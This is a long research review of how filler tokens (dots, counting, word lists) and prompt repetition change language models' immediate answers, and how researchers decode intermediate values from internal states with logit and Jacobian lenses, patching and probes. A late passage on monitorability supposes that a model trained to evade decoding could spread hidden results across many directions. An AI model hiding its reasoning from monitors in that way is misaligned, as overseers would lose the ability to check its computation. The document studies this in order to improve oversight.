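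Repeating the question, unlike adding dots, lets the model process each word of the question with the whole question available. In the first copy, the model processes each word without access to the words after it. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested repetition on seven models in February and March 2025. When the models were told not to reason, it significantly improved 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and worsened none. In the most extreme case, the prompt listed 50 names and asked for the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered 21% of these correctly with one copy of the prompt and 97% with two.

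When Leviathan and colleagues replaced the second copy with periods of the same length, the gain disappeared. One of the models they tested was DeepSeek V3, which gained a lot from dots in tests by Brauer and colleagues. The two teams used different tasks, and Leviathan and colleagues told the models to ignore the periods and gave no examples. Any of these differences might explain the conflicting results. Still, the result from Leviathan and colleagues means that a gain from repetition is weak evidence for a gain from filler tokens, even though the two gains were equal for Opus 4.5 on competition maths.

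Repeating the question can also substitute for examples. On sums of two facts with no examples in the prompt, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when the question appeared once and 84.7% when it appeared five times. Adding ten examples to the five repeats raised the score only to 85.7%. Greenblatt writes that he doesn't know why. Perhaps repeats and examples both mainly help the model adapt to the task, in which case much of this gain would have little to do with extra computation.

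### Why more room can help with a serial problem

Most of the problems in these tests have steps that depend on one another. Greenblatt didn't choose his competition problems for having parts that can be solved in parallel, and Brauer and colleagues' equations form a chain. Filler tokens add no layers, so it may seem odd that they help with these problems.

However, a step in such a chain is rarely a single operation. Multiplying 47 by 86, for example, takes four small products (4 × 8, 4 × 6, 7 × 8 and 7 × 6) and then an addition that combines them with the right number of zeros: 3,200 + 240 + 560 + 42 = 4,042. The model can compute the products in parallel only if it has room for all of them. Otherwise, it has to compute some in a later layer, which delays the addition.

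Suppose a ten-layer model must do four such multiplications in a row, each using the result of the one before. Suppose also that in each layer, one position can compute two small products or do one addition, and that no work happens before the last position of the question. Without filler, each multiplication takes three layers, two for the products and one for the addition, so all four need twelve layers, which is more than the model has. With filler, two neighbouring positions can share the products, so each multiplication takes two layers and all four take eight. Each multiplication starts two layers higher and one position further right than the one before, so four filler tokens are enough.

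Even with filler, each multiplication must finish before the next can begin. Splitting the products more finely would still leave at least two layers per multiplication, because the addition needs its own layer. A chain of six would therefore need at least twelve layers, and a model with fewer available would fail with any number of dots. Filler can thus help a model solve a serial problem within its existing layers if the obstacle was too little width, which is compatible with the theorems that blank tokens add width but no depth.

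Extra positions might also make the steps more reliable. If a model gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes a chain of four steps 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). If three positions computed each step independently and the model used the majority result, each step would be right about 90% of the time and the whole chain 64% of the time. The benefit would be smaller in practice because real positions share the same weights and question, so they will often make the same mistake.

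Both accounts fit the finding that filler seems to help most with arithmetic, where the parts of a step are easy to separate and mistakes are common. They also fit the failure on four-step factual questions, if recalling each fact takes many layers. Greenblatt's results don't show whether filler helps with anything else in the maths problems, because a model that finds the right approach to a word problem but makes arithmetic mistakes would gain from better arithmetic alone.

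### Compared with writing out the steps

Filler recovers only a small part of what a model loses by not reasoning in text. On Greenblatt's competition problems, Opus 4.5 scored 90.6% with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning. It scored 45 points lower when it answered immediately, and filler recovered six of those points. On the questions that link facts, Opus 4.5 got 96.8% right with reasoning, while the best scores with filler were Gemini 3 Pro's 60% for two steps and 34% for three. Baherwani and colleagues also describe the gains on their tasks as small compared with those from ordinary chain of thought. The largest reliable gain in these studies is DeepSeek V3's 30 points on systems of equations, and even with that gain the model got almost four in ten wrong.

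Greenblatt also measured the effect by estimating each model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of problem, in human working time, that the model can solve half the time. Repetition made the horizon about 1.3 times as long for models able to use it, and filler did about the same for the strongest ones.

Newer models have improved by much more than this without a chain of thought. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covered 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and forecast that time horizons for immediate answers could pass 7 minutes by 2028. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's new model on 37 of the same benchmarks, and the result was in line with the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of 30 minutes on maths. Astra did far better than earlier models on tasks that need serial reasoning.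 *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without…* also found it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier in the year, at immediately answering questions with several linked steps. If OpenAI did use looping in Astra, as Fortune relayed, the extra depth may be part of the reason.

A model that gives better immediate answers won't necessarily gain more from filler. A model with more layers, or one that uses its layers better, may more often finish the computation for the same problems without extra positions. Astra already scores at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, so filler could add almost nothing there. To measure filler's effect on such models, researchers will need problems that the models still get wrong when they answer immediately.

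## Does it matter which filler tokens are used, and in what order?

Comparing filler with no filler tests whether extra positions help, while comparing two kinds of filler of the same length tests whether the pattern of tokens matters too. Neither filler sequence has anything to do with the problem, so if the model does better with one of them, the tokens themselves must have improved its internal states. Researchers have found such differences, but these vary a lot between models, and some have more to do with the format of the answer than with reasoning.

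### Seventeen kinds of filler

Baherwani and colleagues compared 17 kinds of filler. A word such as "pause" can be one token while a large number is several, so they adjusted the number of words to give the sequences about the same number of tokens. The table shows how each kind affected Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy when it multiplied four-digit numbers after ten solved examples. Without filler, the model got 90.6% right.

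| Filler | Example | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fibonacci numbers | 1 1 2 3 5 8 | +1.5 |
| Ellipses | rows of dots | +1.4 |
| Digits of pi | 3 1 4 1 5 9 | +1.2 |
| Counting | 1 2 3 4 5 6 | −1.4 |
| Square numbers | 1 4 9 16 25 | −9.8 |
| Prime numbers | 2 3 5 7 11 | −10.0 |
| Random numbers | 47 83 12 91 | −16.0 |
| Alphabet | a b c d e f | −16.3 |
| One repeated word | pause pause pause | −78.9 |
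| Random tokens | xQ7 bR2 mK9 | −89.1 |
| US states | Alabama Alaska Arizona | −89.7 |
| Number words | one two three four | −89.8 |
| Mock Latin | lorem ipsum dolor | −89.9 |
| Colours | red blue green | −90.4 |
| Fruits | apple mango peach | −90.6 |
| NATO alphabet | alpha bravo charlie | −90.6 |
| Animals | cat dog bear wolf | −90.6 |

This model's score fell 1.4 points when the filler counted in digits and 89.8 points when it counted in words, although the two sequences mean the same thing. The large losses mostly reflect the overlong outputs that word lists trigger in this model. When the researchers mixed animal words into the Fibonacci numbers, making a quarter of the tokens animals was enough to trigger these outputs. The gains at the top of the table are small enough to be due to chance.

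Claude Opus 4.5 is much less sensitive to the type of filler. Almost every type raised its accuracy, none lowered it, and counting helped most. Random tokens helped with arithmetic but not with multiplication. Counting and "pause" helped about equally on multiplication, but counting did 4.5 points better on arithmetic.

The same filler can help a model on one task and hurt it on another. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that counting raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on competition maths from 46% to 53% but cut its score on generated arithmetic from 53% to 32%. Repeating the problem instead raised the arithmetic score to 68%, so the model could benefit from some longer prompts on that task.

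*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (Jang, Yang and Augenstein, 2025) tested six filler characters on models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions and no examples. For the smallest model, periods worked best on general knowledge and line breaks on science. Using more than 64 padding tokens, which software normally adds to make texts equally long, badly hurt the performance of every model except Llama-3.1-8B, for which they were the best filler. That model has no padding token of its own, so the researchers used its end-of-text token instead.

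Jang and colleagues compared only the scores of the answer letters, so a model could not lose points by giving its answer in the wrong format. Filler might still have raised accuracy without helping the model reason, for example by weakening a small model's preference for one letter.

### Harmful without examples, helpful with them

The effect of each filler type on Qwen3-235B's multiplication depended heavily on the number of solved examples in the prompt. The table shows Baherwani and colleagues' results for one of the three filler lengths they tried. The spread is the standard deviation, roughly how far a typical filler type was from the average.

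| Examples | Average change (points) | Spread between types | Types that helped | Types that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.8 | 2.9 | 4 | 13 |
| 1 | +2.1 | 1.1 | 16 | 1 |
| 2 | +3.0 | 1.1 | 17 | 0 |
| 10 | +2.1 | 0.5 | 17 | 0 |
| 20 | +1.4 | 0.5 | 17 | 0 |

Thirteen types of filler lowered accuracy without examples, but all of them raised it with ten examples, and some were then among the most helpful. This is probably because the examples contained the same filler as the question. Without examples, nothing shows the model what a list of fruits after a multiplication problem is for, and it may continue the list. Ten examples in which a number follows the fruits show it what should come next. The results without examples therefore reflect how confusing a sequence is more than how well the model can compute over it.

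The ranking of filler types with ten examples may not mean much either, because the types differed by only about half a point. Even if all 17 were equally good, the top scorer on a thousand problems could still land a point or two above average by chance. With 100 filler tokens, the spread fell from 5.2 points without examples to 1.2 with ten, but five types still hurt performance.

Baherwani and colleagues divide the spread by the size of the average change. They take a low ratio as a sign that extra computation matters, and a high ratio as a sign that the particular tokens matter. In the table, the ratio falls from 1.6 without examples to 0.2 with ten. But any cause that all the filler types share could also produce a low ratio, including the greater distance between the question and the answer.

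### Ordered and scrambled filler

In other tests, the type of filler made little difference. On Greenblatt's competition problems, dots and 300 words of mock Latin helped Opus 4.5 about as much as counting did. Brauer and colleagues found that dots, counting and the alphabet worked about equally well when DeepSeek V3 had to add a given number to a recalled fact.

When Brauer and colleagues scrambled the numbers or letters, accuracy levelled off about ten points lower than with the ordered sequences, a gap too large to be chance with 800 questions. Both versions used the same kinds of tokens, so the order must have made the difference. Scrambled filler still beat no filler by about eight points. The researchers conclude that filler needs to be a sequence that doesn't disrupt the model, and that its specific content doesn't matter.

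Counting did no better than dots on this task, even though numbers give each position a different label, which could help the model divide up the work. Scrambled numbers also differ from one another, but they did worse. Predictability is a more likely explanation than distinct labels. Language models learn to predict the next token at every position, which is easy in a row of dots or a count. A scrambled list has no pattern, so the model may use computation searching for one. Nobody has shown that this is the cause, and the ten-point gap comes from one task and one model.

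### Fifty animals and fifty Fibonacci numbers

Baherwani and colleagues tested order more directly by having Qwen3-235B count the variables in a short piece of code. For example, code that sets *x* to 3, *y* to 5 and then *x* to 7 has two variables. With ten examples and 100 filler tokens, animal names raised accuracy a lot and Fibonacci numbers only a little.

The researchers then combined 50 animal tokens with 50 Fibonacci tokens. With the animals first, the model kept most of the benefit of using animals alone. With the Fibonacci tokens first, it did worse than with Fibonacci numbers alone. Both mixtures had the same number of animal tokens and a change of pattern halfway through, so neither factor can explain the difference. Having animal names right before the answer wasn't a problem in itself either, since the model did best when all the filler was animals.

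Early filler positions therefore seem to matter more than late ones. This makes sense because each position can attend only to earlier ones. The positions with Fibonacci numbers can use the vectors at the animal names when the animals come first, but the first 50 positions can't when the animals come last. It is less clear why adding animals at the end was worse than leaving them out.

### Moving the states without the tokens

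To find where in the network the difference arises, the team used activation patching, which replaces internal states in one run with those from another. They took the residual stream at the animal tokens and inserted it at the filler positions of a run with Fibonacci numbers, testing different layers. They measured the result as

recovery = (*P* − *F*) / (*A* − *F*)

where *A* is the accuracy with animals, *F* the accuracy with Fibonacci numbers and *P* the accuracy after patching. If these were 70%, 60% and 69%, recovery would be 0.9, or 90%. The model has 94 layers.

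| Patched layer | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 0 | 95% |
| 10 | 93% |
| 20 | 111% |
| 30 | 114% |
| 40 | 79% |
| 50 | 54% |
| 60 | 40% |
| 70 | −13% |
| 80 | −7% |
| 90 | −6% |

Patching at any layer from 0 to 30 recovered over 90% of the gap. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that the early layers establish the benefit. The layer 0 result is weak evidence for this. The states there are little more than the tokens' embeddings, so replacing them is almost the same as replacing the tokens.

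Replacing the Fibonacci numbers' states with animal states at layer 30 still brings the full benefit, even though the later positions could read only the Fibonacci states in the first 30 layers. What those positions read from the filler in these layers therefore hardly matters. By layer 70, replacing the states no longer helps, which suggests that the later positions have already read the useful information. The useful difference thus seems to pass from the filler to the answer mostly between layers 30 and 70.

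Replacing the state at a single filler position had no meaningful effect, so the benefit must come from many positions rather than one well-chosen word.

### A better workspace or a cue?

One explanation for these results is that animal names put the filler positions into states in which the model computes more effectively. Consistent with this, a simple classifier trained on the states at these positions identified the right answer more often with animals than with Fibonacci numbers. Another explanation is that the animal names act as a cue that changes how the model treats the task, without contributing any computation specific to the problem. The patching results fit both explanations, because a cue could also be spread over many tokens and take effect in the middle layers. Patching in animal states from a different problem would help distinguish them, because a general cue should still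 work but partial results for the wrong problem should not.

On multiplication, counting without examples still improved Qwen3-235B's accuracy when the researchers blocked the filler from attending to the question, so filler can help without carrying information about the question. Random numbers with ten examples gave a similar result, with accuracy of 64.3% without filler, 66.4% with ordinary filler and 68.4% with blocked filler. These differences are small, and the score without filler varied by about a point between runs.

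Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, suggest how a fixed influence could help. They put the filler before the question, where it acts much like the prefix in prefix-tuning and adds a nearly constant vector to the attention output. They argue that this moves more values in the first layer's MLP away from zero and so strengthens the signals from digits and operators. On 500 maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 44.9% with filler, and to 45.8% when they instead moved those values directly. However, they chose the settings separately for each model and benchmark, which probably inflated the gains.

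The kind of filler mattered here too. Slashes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 72.4% to 75.0%, while question marks lowered it to 69.6%. For a DeepSeek maths model, question marks helped more than slashes. Repeating "he" 55 times also helped, but a random sentence hurt. Shi and colleagues explain that repeated tokens all push the attention output in one direction, whereas a sentence adds several different signals. That explanation doesn't easily account for DeepSeek V3, which did as well with counting as with identical dots.

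The fixed influence they describe is also unlikely to explain the larger gains in other models, because Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3 gained little or nothing from filler placed before the question. Announcing filler without including it also had little effect. When Greenblatt told Opus 4.5 to expect filler but left it out, the model scored 45.8%, barely above its usual 45.2%. The simplest explanation for these two models is that many filler patterns provide usable positions and some disrupt the model. The result with animal names is the best evidence that a pattern can help in some further way, but it comes from one model on one task.

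### Why a fixed sequence cannot encode the answer

In the animal experiment, the same kind of list appears whether the code has two variables or five. The list, like a fixed row of dots, can't record the answer, but it can change the internal states the model uses to work on the question.

Choosing the best filler after seeing the results doesn't change this. A choice among 17 types carries at most log<sub>2</sub>17 ≈ 4.1 bits, and the experimenter makes it once for a whole set of problems. The product of two four-digit numbers has seven or eight digits, so a single answer can take more than 20 bits to specify. A good filler can improve many answers without containing any of them, much as a good general instruction can.

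To encode interim results in filler tokens, a model would have to write different sequences for different results, such as "cat dog" for one and "wolf lion" for another. Swapping the sequences between problems should then lead to wrong answers. Qwen3-235B could have developed such a code when Baherwani and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, but the random numbers it wrote helped no more than those the researchers supplied.

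## What do the internal states at filler tokens contain?

Brauer and colleagues examined the internal vectors at filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 to find out whether these vectors hold interim results. Most of their questions asked for the sum of two recalled facts, such as the atomic number of iridium plus that of bromine. The model has to recall 77 and 35 and add them to get 112, with only a label and some dots between the question and the answer.

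### From the question to the dots to the answer

Attention weights show which positions a model reads from. In DeepSeek V3, the position that produces the answer gives 70 to 90% of its attention to the instructions and solved examples at the start of the prompt, leaving about 20% for the problem. Without filler, attention to the question peaks at 15.8%, in layer 40. With filler, the question gets only 3 to 4% of the attention in that layer, while the filler gets 13% with ten dots and 18% with a hundred.

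In the middle layers, the dots give 5 to 12% of their attention to the question, and in layer 40 the later dots give about 20% to the earlier ones. Brauer and colleagues describe this as a relay from question to filler to answer, which largely replaces the direct route from question to answer.

But attention weights don't measure what information the answer position receives. Attention heads often put spare attention on tokens that hold nothing useful, because their weights have to sum to one. If the values at the dots were the same for every problem, the answer position could give them 18% of its attention and still receive no information about iridium.

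### Reading the numbers

The team used the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *Interpreting GPT* (2020), to examine the internal states at the dots. This method scores vocabulary tokens directly from an earlier layer's vector. It often gives sensible results because every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an intermediate vector may already be close to the format of the final one.

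At each layer and position, Brauer and colleagues took the number with the highest score and checked whether it was one of the two facts or their sum. The table covers the 244 of 1,000 questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly with ten dots.

| Value | Where it was clearest | How often it was the top number |
|---|---|---|
| First fact (77) | The label "Filler:" before the dots, layer 50 | 78.7% |
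| Second fact (35) | One of the dots, layer 51 | 57.8% |
| Sum (112) | The answer position, layer 59 | 88.5% |

The first fact was strongest at the start of the filler and the second was strongest further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. Kimi K2 had the same general pattern, as did DeepSeek V3 with counting or with 50 dots. Without filler, the sum was still clear at the answer position, but the two facts were faint and did not appear in separate places.

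The two facts were easiest to read at almost the same depth but at different positions, as one would expect if the filler let the model recall them in parallel. However, the layer where a value is easiest to read need not be the one that computed it. It is less surprising that the sum could be read at layer 59, since that layer is only one step from the model's output.

DeepSeek V3 gets most of these sums wrong. To compare right and wrong answers, the team added up the lens scores from all the filler positions and took the two highest-scoring numbers. The top two were the two facts in 34% of the correct answers and 55% of the wrong ones. The sum was among the top two in 22% of the correct answers but only 2% of the wrong ones. The facts are probably easier to find in wrong answers because the sum rarely takes one of the top two places.

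Brauer and colleagues conclude that the model usually recalls both facts and then fails to add them. The missing sum would be weak evidence by itself, because a model about to answer 111 is unlikely to have 112 near the top of its scores. The presence of both facts is stronger evidence. When the task was to give the last letter of a capital city, the city's name was harder to find when the model answered wrongly than when it answered correctly (48% against 58% for DeepSeek V3), so some of those mistakes probably came from failed recall.

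### Moving one problem's dots into another

Bharadwaj recovered digits from the vectors of a small model trained on dots, but a number that researchers can read from a vector may play no part in the answer. Brauer and colleagues tested this possibility with KV-cache transplants, a form of activation patching.

Suppose the model has to add 93 to the age at which Mozart died in one question, and to the age at which Kierkegaard died in another. The answers are 35 + 93 = 128 and 42 + 93 = 135. The researchers run the model on both questions, then replace the cached keys and values at the dots in every layer of the Mozart run with those from the Kierkegaard run. The text and the rest of the cache stay the same. If the vectors at the dots contain nothing specific to the problem, the swap should make no difference. If they contain the recalled age and the model uses it, 135 should become more likely.

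Across 500 such pairs with 100 dots, the answer to the second question (the donor) rose from rank 96 to rank 11 among the possible next tokens. It became the model's first choice in 13% of pairs, and in 22% of those where the model had originally got the donor question right and the other one wrong.

The rise in rank could only come from the transplanted states, so those states affect the answer. But at rank 11, the donor's answer is still less likely than ten other tokens, so the model usually didn't output it. The answer position can still attend to the question about Mozart, and any tokens between the dots and the answer still carry information from the original dots. DeepSeek V3 also gets about half of these questions right without filler, so it has another way to reach the answer. The dots are one of several sources of information, and after a transplant these sources conflict.

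Such contradictions often disrupt the model's answer without changing it to the donor's. In the systems of equations, where the model has to compute every value from numbers in the prompt, a transplant raised the donor's answer from rank 236 to rank 15. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases but gave the donor's answer in only 6%.

The team also used transplants to test whether the logit lens had located the facts correctly. They used sums of two facts with 50 dots, and marked the 12 filler positions where the first fact was the top number in more than 15% of problems. They then paired questions that shared the second element but not the first, such as iridium plus bromine and gold plus bromine. Transplanting all 53 filler positions, which include the label, raised the donor's answer by 70 places. Transplanting just the 12 marked positions raised it by 65 places, and transplanting just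 the other 41 raised it by 12 places. For the second fact, 16 marked positions produced 49 of the 58 places gained.

This is the best evidence that the lens readings correspond to something the model uses. It applies to DeepSeek V3, and the tests with blocked filler in Qwen3-235B suggest that other models may use filler differently.

### Decoding without knowing what to look for

So far, the researchers had to know that 77 was the number to look for. Someone auditing an unknown computation would not, so Brauer and colleagues also built a decoding method that needs no labels or training:

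1. Take the vectors at every filler position from the second half of the layers, where the logit lens is more reliable, and convert each into scores for the whole vocabulary.
2. From each token's score, subtract its average at that layer and position across many problems. This removes tokens that always score high, such as formatting marks.
3. Add up the remaining scores over all layers and positions, and keep the 50 highest tokens.
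4. Give this list to another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ask it what the first model was working with. This judge sees neither the question nor the answer.

One such list starts with the Chinese word for boron, "Neptune", "filler" and "93". It also includes "5", "Np", "Californ" and "uranium" further down. Boron is element 5 and neptunium, whose symbol is Np, is element 93. These numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium, so the sum may appear in the list as an element's name.

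For problems that the model answered correctly, the table gives the share in which the hidden value was among the top two tokens of the relevant kind or the judge's first two guesses. For sums of two facts, both values had to be among them.

| Hidden value | Model | No judge | Haiku | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 85% | 89% | 94% |
| Two recalled facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 51% | 82% |
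| Two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 74% | 76% | 90% |
| Name of a city or element | DeepSeek V3 | 67% | 86% | 93% |
| Name of a city or element | Kimi K2 | 62% | 84% | 90% |
| Middle value in a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82% | 83% | 83% |

Using Sonnet as a judge more than doubled the success rate on DeepSeek V3's sums of two facts. When the researchers gave the judges lists from the wrong problems, accuracy fell to about 1%, so the judges were not simply guessing likely answers. When the researchers kept only the numbers in the correct lists, Sonnet's accuracy fell to 36%, about the same as with no judge. When they kept the words but replaced the two correct numbers with random ones, it fell to 39%. On Kimi K2, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90% to 73% with only the numbers, and to 28% with the two correct numbers replaced.

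Brauer and colleagues infer that the judge chooses among numbers already in the list, using the words as clues. That explains much of the gain, but Sonnet still identified both numbers in 39% of cases after the researchers removed them from the list. Presumably it can work out 5 from the word "boron". This is a legitimate way to decode DeepSeek's internal states, since the word also comes from them, but it relies on the judge knowing some chemistry. The judges added almost nothing on the equations, which offer no such clues.

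The judges also had help that a real auditor might lack. For sums of two facts, the supposedly neutral prompt asks which two numbers the model was thinking about, which reveals that there are two values and that both are numbers. Subtracting the average requires similar problems with the same filler. With ten dots as filler, Sonnet found both facts in 82% of cases with this step, and still found them in 74% without it.

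When the method misses a value, it usually finds another value from the same calculation. In a problem whose values run 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129, the target is the middle value, 79. Across all such problems, the target was the top-ranked number 55% of the time. When it wasn't, the top-ranked number was the value from the next step in 67% of cases and was unrelated to the problem in only 5%. The method adds up scores over all layers and positions, so the final list doesn't preserve the order of the steps.

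### Dots compared with written steps

The team also used the equations to compare filler with written reasoning. DeepSeek V3 solved 500 problems in each of three ways: immediately, after 25 dots, and after writing out its steps. When it answered immediately, the values all appeared at the answer position, with early steps in lower layers and the answer near the top. With dots, the values appeared in the same order through the layers but were spread across many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it.

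The computation over dots therefore looks like a single forward pass with more room, rather than a silent version of the written solution, as expected if blank tokens add width but no depth. But the comparison is visual and based on averages for a single task, and Brauer and colleagues do not claim that it proves the two computations use different algorithms.

### Information that the model may not use

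Baherwani and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Qwen3-235B's internal states. They averaged the state vectors over the whole filler sequence and, for each layer they tested, trained a probe to predict how many variables a piece of code contained. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

In layer 0 the probes did no better than guessing, as expected, since the filler's embeddings are the same for every problem. From layer 15 on, their accuracy was 59 to 70% with animal names as filler, 45 to 55% with Fibonacci numbers and 41 to 57% with no filler. The probes found nothing useful in a vector from a single position, so the information seems to be spread over the sequence.

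Baherwani and colleagues warn that the model may not use information that a probe can decode. For example, if longer pieces of code tend to have more variables, a probe could often predict the number of variables from information about the code's length, even if the model counts them in some other way.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a clear case in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 represented information without using it for the task. When the model read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" could be read from its internal states whether it had to name the language, name an author who wrote in it or just continue the text. When the researchers swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez,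 but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish.

Brauer and colleagues address this issue for DeepSeek V3 by transplanting states from one problem to another, which shifted the answers accordingly. The probe results for Qwen3-235B lack this support because the researchers moved states between kinds of filler, so it remains unclear whether the information about a particular piece of code affected the answer.

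### Newer lenses

Gurnee and colleagues read Claude's states with a new method, the Jacobian lens. The logit lens assumes that a vector in a middle layer has the same format as one in the last layer, which is often wrong, especially in early layers. To correct for this, the researchers calculate how a small change to a vector in layer ℓ would alter the final vectors at the same position and later ones. They average these effects over a thousand prompts to get a matrix *J*<sub>ℓ</sub>. The lens applies this matrix to the vector *h*<sub>ℓ</sub>, rescales the result and multiplies it by the model's output table *W*<sub>U</sub>:

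scores = *W*<sub>U</sub> norm(*J*<sub>ℓ</sub>*h*<sub>ℓ</sub>)

If *J*<sub>ℓ</sub> leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens.

In one test, researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 without writing out the calculation while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the top tokens went from "arithmetic" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones, before the last layers switched to the rest of the word. A model can thus do an unrelated calculation while writing a meaningful sentence, just as it can over a row of dots. When Claude Opus 4.5 had to answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 immediately, the values 21, 42 and 49 ranked highest in turn at successively later layers. Brauer and colleagues found the same ordering by depth in DeepSeek V3.

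The newer Jacobian lens has not yet shown much more about filler tokens than the logit lens. Brauer and colleagues fitted one to DeepSeek V3, and it located both facts and the sum at the same layers and positions as the logit lens, with accuracies within two points. No other team appears to have repeated their filler experiments, but others have tested the Jacobian lens in other settings. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds that both lenses can reveal intermediate values. But *J-lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* found that even the best version of the Jacobian lens ranked the target tokens roughly a hundred times lower than the logit lens did on that much older model. The variant in *R-lens: making J-lens more faithful on early layers* finds unspoken intermediate values more often than the Jacobian lens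 in larger models, but not in the smallest ones.

### What these methods can miss

All these lenses translate vectors into vocabulary tokens, so they can't show a computation that has no matching words. Some of Claude's counting has no matching words. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude text with lines of a fixed width, and it continued the text with line breaks in about the right places, which requires keeping track of the number of characters. No numbers appeared in the lens during this task. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at many positions. Changing the vectors along the directions for those numbers changed the answer, but the same intervention had no effect on where the model broke its lines.

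The Jacobian lens can express part of a vector as a short list of words. This readable part typically accounts for less than 10% of the variation between vectors, but it matters more than its size suggests. In questions with an unspoken intermediate step, swapping only the readable part of that step's representation changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when the rest was swapped instead. But swaps worked worst for number words. The model may compute with small numbers outside the readable part, or represent them in directions that don't match the tokens. Either would make hidden arithmetic harder to follow.

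Some newer methods describe vectors in sentences, which might help with hidden content that no single token names, such as a goal. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains two of them. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe a vector in a short text and another to rebuild the vector from that text. Researchers judge it by how closely the rebuilt vector matches the original. Brauer and colleagues suggest trying these autoencoders on filler tokens as a next step. The second method, an activation oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the model that answers questions about vectors inserted into its prompt. These methods can also miss content. For example, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) points out that an oracle may fail to report a concept even when a simple probe can detect it in the same vector.

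Brauer and colleagues chose tasks whose hidden steps have names, such as a number or a city, because they could not have checked what they decoded otherwise. They also studied models that nobody had trained to hide anything. When the researchers made the reasoning-trained Kimi K2.5 use filler instead of written steps, it was about as easy to decode as Kimi K2. A model trained to evade decoding might spread its results over many directions or make them look like ordinary processing of the filler. The team leaves open whether anyone could still decode such a model. All these methods need access to the model's internal states, which the developers of Claude, Gemini and GPT don't give to outsiders.

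## How far does the answer depend on the steps written in an ordinary chain of thought?

How much a model's answer depends on the written steps in an ordinary chain of thought varies greatly by task. Researchers have tested this by altering the steps, cutting the chain short, and reading the model's internal states as it writes. Changing one digit sometimes changes everything after it, but in other cases the model would have given the same answer after the first sentence.

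### Changing a number in the working

Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*, compare written steps to variables, which store values until a program needs them. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, on long multiplication and on a grid problem. In the grid problem, the model must find the route with the largest sum from the top left corner to the bottom right, moving only right or down. The model's chain of thought is a second grid that lists the best total for reaching each cell, which is the cell's own number plus the larger of the totals above it and to its left. If a cell holds 61 and those two totals are 20 and 56, its total is 61 + 56 = 117.

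Without a chain, the model began to struggle when both numbers in a multiplication had three digits, and it failed completely on larger numbers. With a chain, it was almost perfect. It did just as well when the researchers trained it on chains without words, in which "7*2=14, digit 4, carry 1" became "7*2 4 1". This model therefore didn't need the words, but the shortened chain still contained all the intermediate results.

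A model could write such results correctly and still work out the answer in some other way. To test for this, Zhu and colleagues replaced one number in a finished chain with a random one, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. When the model multiplied 8,493 by 7, for example, it first wrote that 3 × 7 gives the digit 1 and a carry of 2. The researchers changed the carry to 4. The model could have recomputed the carry from the question, but it used the written one, getting 9 × 7 + 4 = 67 instead of 65 in the next step and a final answer of 59,471 instead of 59,451.

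On multiplications of four-digit numbers, the result changed exactly as predicted in 7,383 of 9,999 cases, and the success rate was higher on the grid problem. About half of the 2,616 failures on multiplication came from shortcuts, which shows that some steps can have no effect on the answer even in a task where the chain is essential. For example, in the chain for 7,967 × 1,000, the researchers changed a carry from 0 to 9. The next digit changed accordingly, but the model still gave the product as 7,967,000. It had apparently copied the number, as people do when they multiply by 1, and ignored the digits it had just written.

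The model had trained on tens of thousands of chains in which each number follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The experiment therefore shows that written values can carry the computation, but not how often they do in a large model's looser reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues also tested how much a chain can leave out. They replaced the digits of each total in the grid problem with a single special token, then merged neighbouring tokens to shrink the 5 × 5 grid to 3 × 3. The model now had to do up to three additions and comparisons between one written value and the next, instead of one. It still succeeded with one- or two-digit totals, but its accuracy on larger totals fell almost to zero, so it could skip steps only when it could do the missing work between tokens.

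### Moving one state out of the chain

Written values matter partly because of the internal states that form at their positions. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, 2026) tested how much one of these states can contribute. They gave two open models the 1,319 GSM8K test questions twice, once asking for step-by-step reasoning and once for the answer alone. They then took the vector at one token of the chain, inserted it into the same layer at the last position of the direct-answer prompt, and let the model continue.

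Llama 3.1 8B got 8.7% of the questions right when it answered directly and 84.6% with a chain of thought. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one transplanted vector led to the right answer. These questions include all but six of the roughly 200 the model had got wrong with a chain of thought.

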